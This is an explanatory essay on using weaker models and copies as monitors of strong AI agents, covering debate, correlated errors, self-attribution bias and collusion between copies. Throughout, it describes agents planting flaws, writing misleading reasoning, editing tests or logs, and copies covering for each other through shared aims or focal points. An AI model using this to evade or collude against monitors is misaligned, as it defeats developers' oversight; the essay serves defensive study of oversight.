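In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a judge that could see everything. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a second copy of it, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. The judge, a weaker model, then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving every solution.

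In three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy. The rate at which judges endorsed wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected hardly any more of the right ones. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference. The critics in those pairings were about as good as the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges did less checking of their own when there was a critic. Debate seems to help when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

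A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement, so the method takes less computation than a full debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra round can help more when the debate is part of training. When the judge was deliberately weakened, one more rebuttal raised accuracy almost to the level reached with a normal judge and no extra rebuttal. The extra rebuttal gave no advantage when the judge was normal.

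Debate may help people more reliably than it helps weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the share of people who chose the correct claim from 41% to 58%, while consultancy made no significant difference. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Both models were right far more often than the people before the debate, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall.

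For a developer with a weak trusted monitor, the main difficulty is that the critic must be a strong model, and the available strong models are usually untrusted. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. A critic that doesn't mention a harmful change gives the weak monitor no help, and one that argues the change is safe could make the monitor's judgment worse.

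A weak model can also critique a stronger one's work. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small model commented on a larger one's answers, and the larger one then revised them. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the larger model's correct answers rose from 43 to 45, although the critic could solve only 24 itself. On a test of following instructions, the larger model's score rose from 62% to 72%. But it also rose to 68% when the researchers selected critiques that had misled the model, where they could find any, so part of the improvement may come from having a second attempt. This kind of help only works if the stronger model tries to improve its answer. An agent that had planted a flaw could ignore the criticism or use it to hide the flaw better.

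### Can several weak monitors replace a strong one?

Weak models are often cheap enough that a developer could run five of them and flag an action if any one raises an alarm. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same actions. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* expresses this by giving each item its own probability, a, of getting past a single checker. If the checkers are copies of one model, or related models with the same blind spots, then:

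share of harmful actions that all k monitors miss = average of a^k over those actions

Suppose a weak monitor misses 40% of harmful actions. If every harmful action has an independent 40% chance of getting past each monitor, five such monitors together miss only about 1%. But suppose 30% of the harmful actions are too hard for any of the monitors to understand, and each of the others has an independent one-in-seven chance of getting past each monitor. One monitor still misses 40%, but two miss about 31% and five miss about 30%. Adding more monitors can't reduce the share missed below 30%.

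A strong monitor can catch some of the actions that a whole group of weak monitors misses, because it understands more. Adding weak monitors mostly removes careless errors, and a second one may remove nearly all of them. Each extra monitor also adds false alarms.

Letting the monitors discuss or vote doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In Carro and colleagues' tests with panels of three to seven AI judges, neither voting nor deliberation significantly improved the group's accuracy. In panels of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. The reverse was true in panels of different models, which suggests that developers who want several weak monitors should choose them from different families. Among people, by contrast, voting weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

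### Keeping to a promised error rate

A weak monitor of uncertain quality would be easier to rely on if the developer could guarantee a limit on how much harm gets through. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a way to do this by adjusting a system's strictness as it works. In their experiment, GPT-5.4 proposed several patches for each of 300 software tasks, and some of the patches contained deliberate vulnerabilities. One or more small overseers, copies of GPT-5.4-mini, scored the patches. The strictness setting determined how heavily the overseers' concerns counted when the system chose a patch. After every task, the system updated the setting:

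new strictness = old strictness + step size × (outcome − target)

The outcome is 1 if the chosen patch was harmful and 0 if it was harmless. With a target of 5%, a harmful patch raises the strictness by 0.95 steps, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05 steps. Nineteen harmless patches cancel the effect of one harmful patch, so the setting is stable only when one patch in 20 is harmful.

When the target was 5% harmful patches, 7.1% of the chosen patches were harmful with one overseer, 6.4% with two, and 4.7% with ten. When the target was 20%, the rates were 21.4%, 20.7% and 19.4%. Small overseers therefore kept the rate fairly close to the target, and adding more of them brought it closer.

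These figures are weak evidence of how well the overseers could recognise a vulnerability, because the system can meet its target even with poor overseers. The method requires a harmless option that is always available, and the system falls back on it more often when the overseers are poor. A weak monitor therefore reduces the amount of work done rather than increasing harm.

The method also needs feedback after each task on whether the patch was harmful. This was easy in the experiment because the researchers knew which patches contained vulnerabilities. In real work, the developer wouldn't find out about successful sabotage, so the system would count it as harmless and become less strict. Overman and Bayati add that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A developer who wanted at most one harmful action in 100,000 would need far more than 100,000 reliable outcomes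 before the guarantee meant much, and might not be able to tolerate even one failure while collecting them.

A developer can promise a false-alarm rate much more easily, because ordinary work produces plenty of harmless actions to measure it on. The developer can record the monitor's scores for a few weeks and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of actions exceed.

### Logs, test results and the agent's reasoning

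A developer can also help a weak monitor by showing it more than the agent's commands. Suppose an agent deletes a file called "session_old". The command alone doesn't reveal whether the file matters. A system log might show that the file recorded who had logged in, and that the agent had opened it a minute earlier. A test might show that an alarm no longer works once the file is gone. The agent's written reasoning might even mention that the file should disappear before the review. Any of these would help the monitor see that something is wrong with less understanding of the system.

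Logs and test results are most useful when the agent can't alter them. An agent that can edit the tests can make them pass, and one that can write to the log can leave out its own actions. A developer can prevent both by keeping these records on a system the agent can't access. This doesn't work for the agent's reasoning, because the agent always writes it.

An agent's reasoning can reveal a plan that would be hard to infer from its actions, particularly if the agent has to write out its reasoning to complete a long task. But the reasoning can also contain a harmless explanation for a harmful action. If the agent writes that "session_old" is left over from a test, a weak monitor that can't verify this might rate the deletion as less suspicious than if it had seen only the command. The monitor is then like a judge in consultancy, who hears only one side. Elasky and colleagues found that a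 one-sided defence made judges more likely to approve a solution, whether it was right or wrong.

A monitor that can read a model's reasoning may still be unable to use it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions: whether the reasoning is visible, whether it is faithful (reflects the computation behind the answer), and whether a monitor can detect the problem from what it sees. In one study, models analysed code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 analyses by a small DeepSeek model, it gave the right grade 42% of the time, whereas grading every analysis as correct would have been right 53% of the time.

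In one case, the DeepSeek model claimed that hidden null characters in a piece of text could make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury unanimously accepted this, but the overflow can't happen because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The jury included GPT-5.4, a much more capable model than the one it was grading, which suggests that neither greater capability nor full information guarantees a good verdict. When the researchers told the jury to be stricter and quote evidence from the code, it graded almost no analysis as correct. The new instruction seems to have raised the jury's threshold for accepting an analysis without improving its ability to tell correct analyses from incorrect ones.

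A monitor that succeeds may not be relying on the model's reasoning. Li and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could tell when a hint attributed to an authority had changed a model's answer. The monitor could do this on a small set of cases, but so could a simple rule based only on the final answer.

A developer can measure how much an agent's reasoning helps a monitor by testing the monitor on the same planted sabotage with and without that reasoning. If the catch rate were 40% without the reasoning and 70% with it, the reasoning would be useful against that kind of sabotage. But the agent in such a test usually causes harm because the researchers told it to, and it may discuss its instructions openly. An agent that meant to cause harm might leave its plan out of the reasoning or write a misleading account. If the monitor trusted that reasoning, it could catch fewer than the 40% it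 would catch without it.

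## Does a copy of the strong model judge its own work fairly?

A copy of the agent can misjudge the agent's work even without harmful intent. It may prefer text in its own style. It may share the agent's blind spots and miss the same mistakes. It may also judge an action too leniently if it has just taken that action itself.

A monitor's preference for its own style probably does little harm, because the developer can correct for it by moving the alarm threshold. Going easy on its own actions can do a lot of harm, but the developer can mostly prevent it by showing the monitor each action in a new conversation. Shared blind spots are harder to remove, because every copy had the same training.

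### Preferring its own style

Developers often use language models as judges to pick the better of two answers. Several research groups have reported that these judges pick their own answers too often, a tendency known as self-preference. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Play Favorites* (2025) addresses this by comparing a model's scores for its own answers with an independent judge's scores for the same answers, and adjusting for the fact that some judges give higher scores in general.

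A judge that votes for its own inferior answer may not be showing favouritism either. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of the two, replaced it with a similarly poor answer from a third model, and asked the judge again. The judges often voted for that answer too, probably because they found these questions hard and were partly guessing. On an instruction-following test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers 38% of its vote, only 5 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, just 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction.

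The remaining self-preference tended to be larger in larger models. On the same test, a version of Qwen2.5 with over four times as many parameters gave its own inferior answers only 22% of its vote, but that was 12 percentage points more than it gave others' inferior answers.

Judges also favour answers from other models in their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open models, with no model judging its own answers. Answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from judges of the same family than from other judges. Text from the same family was also about twice as predictable to the judge, word by word, and controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. Much of the preference may therefore be for familiar text, though this statistical association doesn't prove the cause.

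These judges choose between rival answers, whereas a monitor scores one action at a time, and all the actions come from the same agent. If familiarity lowered the suspicion scores of harmful and harmless actions equally, their ranking would stay the same, and the developer could restore the catch rate by lowering the threshold. In signal detection theory, such an equal shift changes the monitor's response bias but not its sensitivity. Familiarity would make the monitor worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones only if it lowered the scores of the harmful actions more.

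### Sharing the agent's blind spots

Suppose an agent has learned, wrongly, that a certain library function checks a user's permissions. It writes code that relies on the function and adds no check of its own. A copy of the agent that reviews the code has learned the same error, so it does not flag the missing check.

An agent's mistake goes undetected only if the monitor misses it. If the agent errs on 10% of tasks and the monitor independently misses 10% of errors, 1% of tasks end in an undetected error. If the monitor misses every error the agent makes, 10% do. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example, with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincide.

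Error consistency measures how far two models' errors coincide:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. Chance agreement is the share expected from two models with the same accuracies but independent errors. k is 0 when observed agreement equals chance agreement, and 1 when the models are right and wrong on exactly the same items.

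Take two models that are each right 90% of the time, and that are both right or both wrong on 91% of items. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so:

k = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

The models each err on 10% of items and differ on 9%. Since they are equally accurate, each is the only one to err on 4.5% of items, and both err on 5.5%. When one errs, the other also errs 55% of the time, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. If reviewing an answer were just like answering the question again, a monitor this similar to its agent would catch 45% of the agent's errors, rather than the 90% that a monitor with independent errors would catch.

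Error consistency counts two models as agreeing when both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended the measure so that models agree only when they choose the same answer. Their version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option:

observed agreement = average over questions of the sum, over options, of (first model's probability × second model's probability)

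Observed agreement is how often the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The researchers adjusted chance agreement to match by including the chance that two wrong models happen to pick the same wrong option.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered 8,707 difficult questions correctly. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy could explain part of this, because capable models may resemble capable judges and also deserve high scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Squaring these figures shows that similarity accounted for 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy left unexplained.

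In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged a small model from its own family to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model to be right 67% of the time, even though the small Qwen model scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41% versus 51%).

Shared mistakes can produce results like these without any favouritism. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model as the judge and marked the other models' answers against the judge's own. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

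### Do errors grow more alike as models improve?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. The mistakes were more alike in the more accurate bands. If this continues, a developer that buys a strong monitor from another company will gain less and less over using a copy of its own model.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger collection of over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a harder set, mostly with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for which company made them.

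A serious objection to measures like these is that they can be well above zero for two models that share nothing except finding the same questions hard. Suppose two models always get 80% of questions right, and each has an independent 50% chance of being right on each of the other 20%. Each model is then right 90% of the time, and the two agree on 90% of questions, which gives a k of 0.44.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this objection on the two question sets that Kim and colleagues had used. When they added each question's difficulty to the chance baseline, the excess agreement shrank greatly and became slightly negative for some pairs of models. But difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, and a question that misleads every model looks the same as a hard one. OpenAI's models showed almost no excess agreement when the researchers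 analyzed them alone, but showed it again as the researchers added models from other companies. The data could not show which explanation was correct.

Software engineers have met a similar problem. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people at two universities independently write a program to the same specification. Across a million test inputs, multiple programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and people working separately made mistakes on the same parts.

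A mistake that the monitor misses does the same damage whether the cause is difficulty or shared training, but the remedy differs. If the cause is shared training, a monitor with different training should help. If it is difficulty, the developer needs a more able monitor or an outside check, such as a test result.

A test of newer models supports the view that strong models' errors overlap heavily. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. When two models are equally accurate, this correlation equals k, so the errors of these models from three different companies overlapped slightly more than those of the pair in the worked example. Five small open models averaged only 66% accuracy, and the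 average correlation between their errors was 0.20.

Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for each item's difficulty, measured by how the small models did on it, and the correlation among frontier models' errors barely changed. That measure could miss items that are hard only for strong models. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the same three frontier models were right only 71% of the time, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.60. A large overlap can therefore occur without high accuracy, but its cause is still unclear.

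### What a second opinion is worth

As with groups of weak monitors, several judges whose errors coincide provide less evidence than their number suggests. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this formula to a panel of nine models and finds that they provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. More copies of a single strong monitor would add even less. If the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.8, five copies would provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent monitors.

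Voting can therefore waste knowledge that some models have. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

A very different model is not automatically a better monitor, because it may also be much less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of the small open ones. Their figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose a frontier model makes 1,000 two-way choices and gets 80 wrong. A second model makes the same choices, and the developer flags every case where the two disagree. The table's last row describes a hypothetical copy, with an invented error correlation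 of 0.8:

| Second model | Accuracy | Error correlation | Errors flagged (of 80) | Correct choices flagged (of 920) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open model | 66% | 0.07 | 44 | 304 |
| Frontier model from another company | 92% | 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
| Copy of the first model | 92% | 0.8 | 15 | 15 |

The small model flags the most errors, 44, but people would have to read 348 cases to find them. If they had time for only 30, picked at random from the flagged cases, they would find about four errors using the small model and 15 using the copy. With time for 64, they would find eight using the small model and 32 using the other company's frontier model. A more capable monitor is therefore more useful when reading time is limited. But the copy would never lead people to more than 15 errors, however much time they had, because it makes the same mistake as the strong model on the other 65. Real monitors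 give graded scores, so people could read a small model's highest-scoring flags first and find more errors than they would with a random pick.

### Going easy on what it has just done

Coding agents often review their own changes before submitting them. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rate an action differently when it appears to be their own, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They presented the same action in different ways. In the baseline, a user showed the model the action in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the "previous turn" version, the action appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the model acted and rated the action in a single reply.

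In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote fixes for real software problems and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. Automated tests showed which fixes worked. The researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated good fixes from bad ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

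GPT-5's AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 for its previous turn and 0.89 in the same turn. This means it ranked about 1% of pairs wrongly in a new conversation, 8% after a previous turn and 11% in the same turn. The effect on a monitor with a strict threshold could be much larger. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would have a catch rate of about 83% at an AUROC of 0.99, 37% at 0.92 and 28% at 0.89. At either of the lower AUROCs, the strong monitor would catch far less than the weak monitor from the earlier example, which catches 60%. These catch rates are only rough estimates, since ratings on a ten-point scale don't follow smooth curves.

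GPT-5 rated bad fixes higher when it had just written them, while its ratings of good fixes changed less. This made the two groups harder to tell apart, so moving the threshold would not solve the problem.

Some of the shifts were extreme. In one setting, models were five times more likely to approve an insecure change if a malicious instruction hidden in the code had led them to write it themselves. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had leaked them itself. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias.

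### Why naming the author did not cause the bias

The models' leniency does not seem to come from knowing that they wrote the code. Khullar and colleagues presented the same insecure code in a new conversation and varied only whether they said that the model had written it, said that another model had, or did not mention an author. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale.

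In the coding tasks, the bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself and the action appeared in its own turn. The bias mostly shrank or disappeared when the researchers put another model's work there instead. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to behave as coherent agents may distort their ratings. Once the conversation contains the action, a favourable rating is more consistent with it than an admission that the action was bad. A new conversation with the words "you wrote this" identifies the author but contains no earlier behaviour for the model to stay consistent with. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not establish the mechanism.

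Other evidence suggests that labels can matter. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as someone else's, regardless of who had made them. Without the labels, the judges no longer favoured their own selections. The task had no correct answers, so labels may have influenced the scores more than they would in a review of insecure code. Developers can leave the author's name out of the monitor's instructions without any drawback.

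These results are mostly reassuring about using a copy as a separate monitor. The copy reads the agent's actions in a new conversation, as in the baseline, so it should avoid most of the bias. Some risk remains, because in a set of simulated computer tasks the models became more lenient even towards actions they had not produced. Khullar and colleagues also didn't test long sessions, in which a monitor would read hundreds of steps in a style very similar to its own. Blind spots come from training, so a new conversation doesn't remove them.

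### Why tests on fixed examples flatter these monitors

A developer would normally test a monitor on stored good and bad actions produced by other models or people, where self-attribution bias is weakest. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, its AUROC was 0.99 even with the fixes placed in its own turn. GPT-5's AUROCs for the same kind of rating on its own fixes were 0.92 and 0.89. Some of the gap could come from differences between the two monitors, but Khullar and colleagues also saw the bias concentrated on models' own work in other settings.

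A developer that relied on the stored collection would set its threshold for a monitor with an AUROC of 0.99, but the monitor would perform much worse in deployment. Such a test would also hide blind spots that the monitor shares with the agent. As with a weak monitor, the test has to use the agent's own errors. It also has to present them in exactly the format the monitor will see in deployment.

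The bias also makes a monitor's failures harder to interpret. A model with no hidden aims can approve its own bad work, so a low suspicion score doesn't prove collusion. Khullar and colleagues add that ruling out deliberate scheming would not rule out failures that look like collusion.

### Is the copy still the better judge?

GPT-5 achieved an AUROC of 0.99 when judging its own fixes in a new conversation, which is strong evidence that a copy can judge its own work fairly. Any blind spots that caused the errors should also have hidden them from the copy, yet it separated the bad fixes from the good ones almost perfectly. Reading a finished fix may reveal problems that were not apparent while writing it. However, this is a single result on one kind of task, and it conflicts with the large overlaps that researchers have found on questions of knowledge. A copy probably judges its own work well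 when the evidence of a mistake is in front of it, but badly when seeing the mistake requires knowledge it lacks.

Shared blind spots matter less for sabotage than for accidents. An agent that plants a flaw on purpose understands the flaw, so an honest copy should have the knowledge to recognise it. Accidents usually happen because the agent has misunderstood something, and its copy may misunderstand it too.

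Shared blind spots weaken the earlier argument that accidents favour the strong monitor. In that example, half the harm was accidental, and the strong monitor was the better choice until the probability of collusion, q, reached two thirds. Suppose shared blind spots cut its catch rate on accidents from 80% to 45%, as in the worked example for k. It would then catch 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.9(1 − q) of all harm, and the weak monitor would catch more once q passed 28%. The weak monitor's catch rate on accidents, 50% in the example, also depends on its blind spots being different from the agent's.

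### A weaker model from the same family

A developer might choose a smaller model from the agent's own family, hoping for a trusted monitor that understands the agent's work. Such a model should show little self-attribution bias, which was strongest when a model rated its own work. It would probably still prefer familiar text, since Awuni and colleagues found that preference within model families.

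The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family share blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on one question set and 2 on the other. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of 21 judges to check product data, reports an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Each judge combined a model with a prompt, so pairs within a family may be more alike than a large model and its smaller relative. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of three Google Gemini models were about as correlated with one another as those of frontier models from different companies. Among the small open models they tested, errors were more correlated within families on one dataset and less correlated on another.

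A smaller model from the same family could be worse than a copy at catching accidents. If a company trained it to imitate the large model, it might know only part of what the large model knows. In the extreme case, it would make every mistake the agent makes and more, so it would catch none of the agent's mistakes caused by wrong or missing knowledge, though it could still recognise some sabotage.

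A small model from another family may make more independent errors. The correlation of 0.07 between frontier and small open models supports this, but those models differed in ability as well as family, so it's unclear which difference mattered. A developer can compare its own candidates by having each one review the agent's work on a few hundred tasks with known answers.

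## Why might a copy cover for the model it monitors?

A copy that shares the agent's blind spots lets harm through by mistake. It might also notice the harm and deliberately not report it, which is collusion. A human supervisor usually wants something in return for staying silent, but a copy might collude without a reward because it may already have the same goals as the agent.

### Buying a supervisor's silence

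*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) sets out economists' standard model of collusion between people. The model has three parties. The principal owns the business and sets everyone's pay. The agent, here a human worker, does the job and knows how easy it is. The supervisor watches the worker for the principal and sometimes finds proof that the job is easy. The supervisor can hide this proof but can't invent it. Because the supervisor sometimes finds nothing, the principal can't tell whether a supervisor who reports nothing is hiding proof.

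Suppose a new machine lets a factory worker finish the day's quota in five hours instead of eight. If the foreman reports this, the owner will raise the quota and the worker will lose three free hours, which are worth €60 to him. The worker would therefore pay up to €60 for the foreman's silence. If the owner offers a €40 bonus for such reports, any payment between €40 and €60 leaves both men better off than a report would. The foreman can be expected to stay silent when:

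most the worker would pay > reward for reporting

The owner can prevent the deal by raising the bonus above €60. Otherwise the owner pays for supervision and learns little from it. Tirole thought such coalitions could considerably reduce supervisory effort and communication within an organisation.

A worker can also pay the foreman not to look in the first place. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model and showed that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. A monitor that deliberately skimmed everything would also reveal that it was skimming, because it would miss ordinary bugs as well as sabotage. A greater danger to a developer is a monitor that reads carefully, reports most of what it finds and hides only the few actions that matter to it.

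### Copies need no payment

Tirole's supervisor doesn't care whether the worker gets away with anything, except for the money. A copy of the agent might care. Let v be the value that the monitor puts on the success of a harmful act, and r the value it puts on reporting the act. For a language model, r represents how strongly its training disposes it to report harm, and v how strongly its other aims push it towards letting this harm happen. The monitor stays silent when:

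v > r

Because no payment changes hands, an auditor has none to find, and the two copies have nothing to negotiate. The developer also can't set the reward as the factory owner did. The owner could estimate that three free hours are worth about €60 to the worker, but a developer doesn't know v and can't be sure how large an r its training has produced.

A copy must also meet some conditions before v matters. One is that the agent's plan must serve the monitor's goals. Suppose the agent opens a hole in a login system and plans to use it a week later. A copy with the same harmful aim would meet this condition, but an honest copy would not.

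To cover for the agent, the monitor also has to recognise that the agent opened the hole deliberately. A monitor that takes the hole for an accident has no reason to hide it and will probably report it like any other bug. A copy understands the agent's work well and so is good at recognising sabotage, which makes it both more accurate as a monitor and more capable of covering for the agent. A weak monitor might fail to cover for the agent even if it were inclined to.

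Finally, the monitor has to expect the agent to rely on its silence. The hole achieves nothing unless the agent comes back to use it, and an agent that expected a report would have little reason to come back. Silence is also useless to the monitor if the "sabotage" is a test that the developer has planted. If p is the chance that silence leads to success, the condition becomes:

p × v > r

A monitor that values success ten times as much as reporting would stay silent only if it thought this chance was above 10%.

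The four conditions (the three above, and valuing success more than reporting) are unlikely to be independent, because a single harmful aim that is strong enough and shared by every copy could satisfy most of them at once. If they were independent, and the monitor had a 50% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all four only about 6% of the time.

### How copies could coordinate without talking

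The agent also has to predict the monitor. Suppose successful sabotage is worth 10 points to the agent, and getting caught costs it 30. If s is the chance that the monitor stays silent, and the monitor notices everything, the agent gains on average from trying only when:

10s − 30(1 − s) > 0, so s > 75%

Suppose a copy would stay silent in 34% of the cases where a misaligned agent could attempt sabotage, the same figure as in the earlier example of two kinds of misalignment. If the agent can't tell which cases these are, it faces a 34% chance of silence every time and never tries. If it can tell, it tries in exactly those cases, so the probability of collusion given an attempt, q, is 100%. The developer would find no sabotage in either situation, so it couldn't tell which one it was in.

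Copies might predict each other well because they reason alike. Philosophers study this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the two players are twins who think in the same way. Suppose two copies have each taken a forbidden shortcut, and the developer asks each to review the other's work. They can't communicate, and each cares only about its own points. A copy gets 3 points if its own shortcut goes unreported, plus 1 point if it reports the other's. The table gives the first copy's points and then the second's:

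| | Second copy stays silent | Second copy reports |
|---|---|---|
| First copy stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First copy reports | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. One copy's choice has no effect on the other's, and reporting earns an extra point whatever the other does. So two copies that follow this theory both report and get 1 point each.

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that a reasoner would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. Because the copies think alike, a copy that finds itself choosing silence has evidence that the other is choosing silence too. If m is the probability that both make the same choice, then:

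expected points from silence = 3m

expected points from reporting = m + 4(1 − m) = 4 − 3m

A copy that treats its own choice as evidence of the other copy's choice expects more points from staying silent than from reporting when m, the probability that both make the same choice, is above two thirds. When m is 95%, silence earns 2.85 points on average and reporting earns 1.15, so two copies that reason this way both stay silent and get 3 points each.

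Causal and evidential decision theory give different advice only when m is above two thirds. A causal theorist objects that a copy's choice is evidence of what the other copy will do but doesn't influence it, so a copy that stays silent gives up a point it could have had. An evidential theorist replies that copies who reason causally end up with a third of the points. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right. A developer would need to know which theory a model's choices resemble, and they may resemble neither.

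Unlike the twins, an ordinary monitor reads the agent's action before it decides. Once it has seen the hole in the login system, its choice can't be evidence about whether the agent opened it. A monitor that cared only about its own points would then report the hole under either theory, unless it treated its choice as evidence about what other copies were doing elsewhere. Some newer decision theories recommend following the rule one would have wanted all copies to adopt in advance, and a monitor that did so might still stay silent.

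If the copies share an aim beyond their own points, they face no dilemma, because both want the sabotage to succeed. The monitor can then decide to stay silent through causal reasoning alone. A developer therefore has more reason to worry about whether copies share aims than about which decision theory they follow.

Even copies that share an aim need to predict what the other will do. The economist Thomas Schelling, who described this problem in 1960, asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they hadn't arranged a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points, which people choose because they expect the other person to choose them too. Copies should be better at this than strangers, since what seems obvious to one will probably seem obvious to the other.

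The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed some signs of this. Wijk and colleagues found that two of them separately came up with the same way of organising messages, about five hours apart. Agents also often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense alone, perhaps because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

However, reporting could be the focal point instead of silence. The monitor has instructions to report harm, and the agent can guess what they are. If both copies see reporting as the obvious thing for a monitor to do, the agent will expect a report, and may decide against doing harm even if it wants to.

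### Reasons to doubt that copies would act as a team

Copies of a model have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. They may still have different goals, because much of what a language model pursues in a session comes from its instructions. The agent might be instructed to finish a feature and the monitor to look for sabotage. In debate experiments, copies of one model argue against each other.

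A selfish copy might have no reason to help either. Training often rewards a model for how well its own session goes. If the model comes to want only a high score in that session, it places no value on another copy's success. Its v is then zero, so even a slight disposition to report would make it report.

If the agent's misalignment depends on context, whatever triggered it might not affect a monitor the same way, because the monitor has a different task.

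A model trained to monitor may not cover for its copy at all. If a developer trains a model on thousands of transcripts and rewards it for flagging harm, the most direct thing for it to learn is to flag harm. To collude, it would also need an aim that the developer didn't intend, and that aim would have to override its training when the copy did something harmful. Developers can explain a monitor's ordinary successes and mistakes without assuming such an aim.

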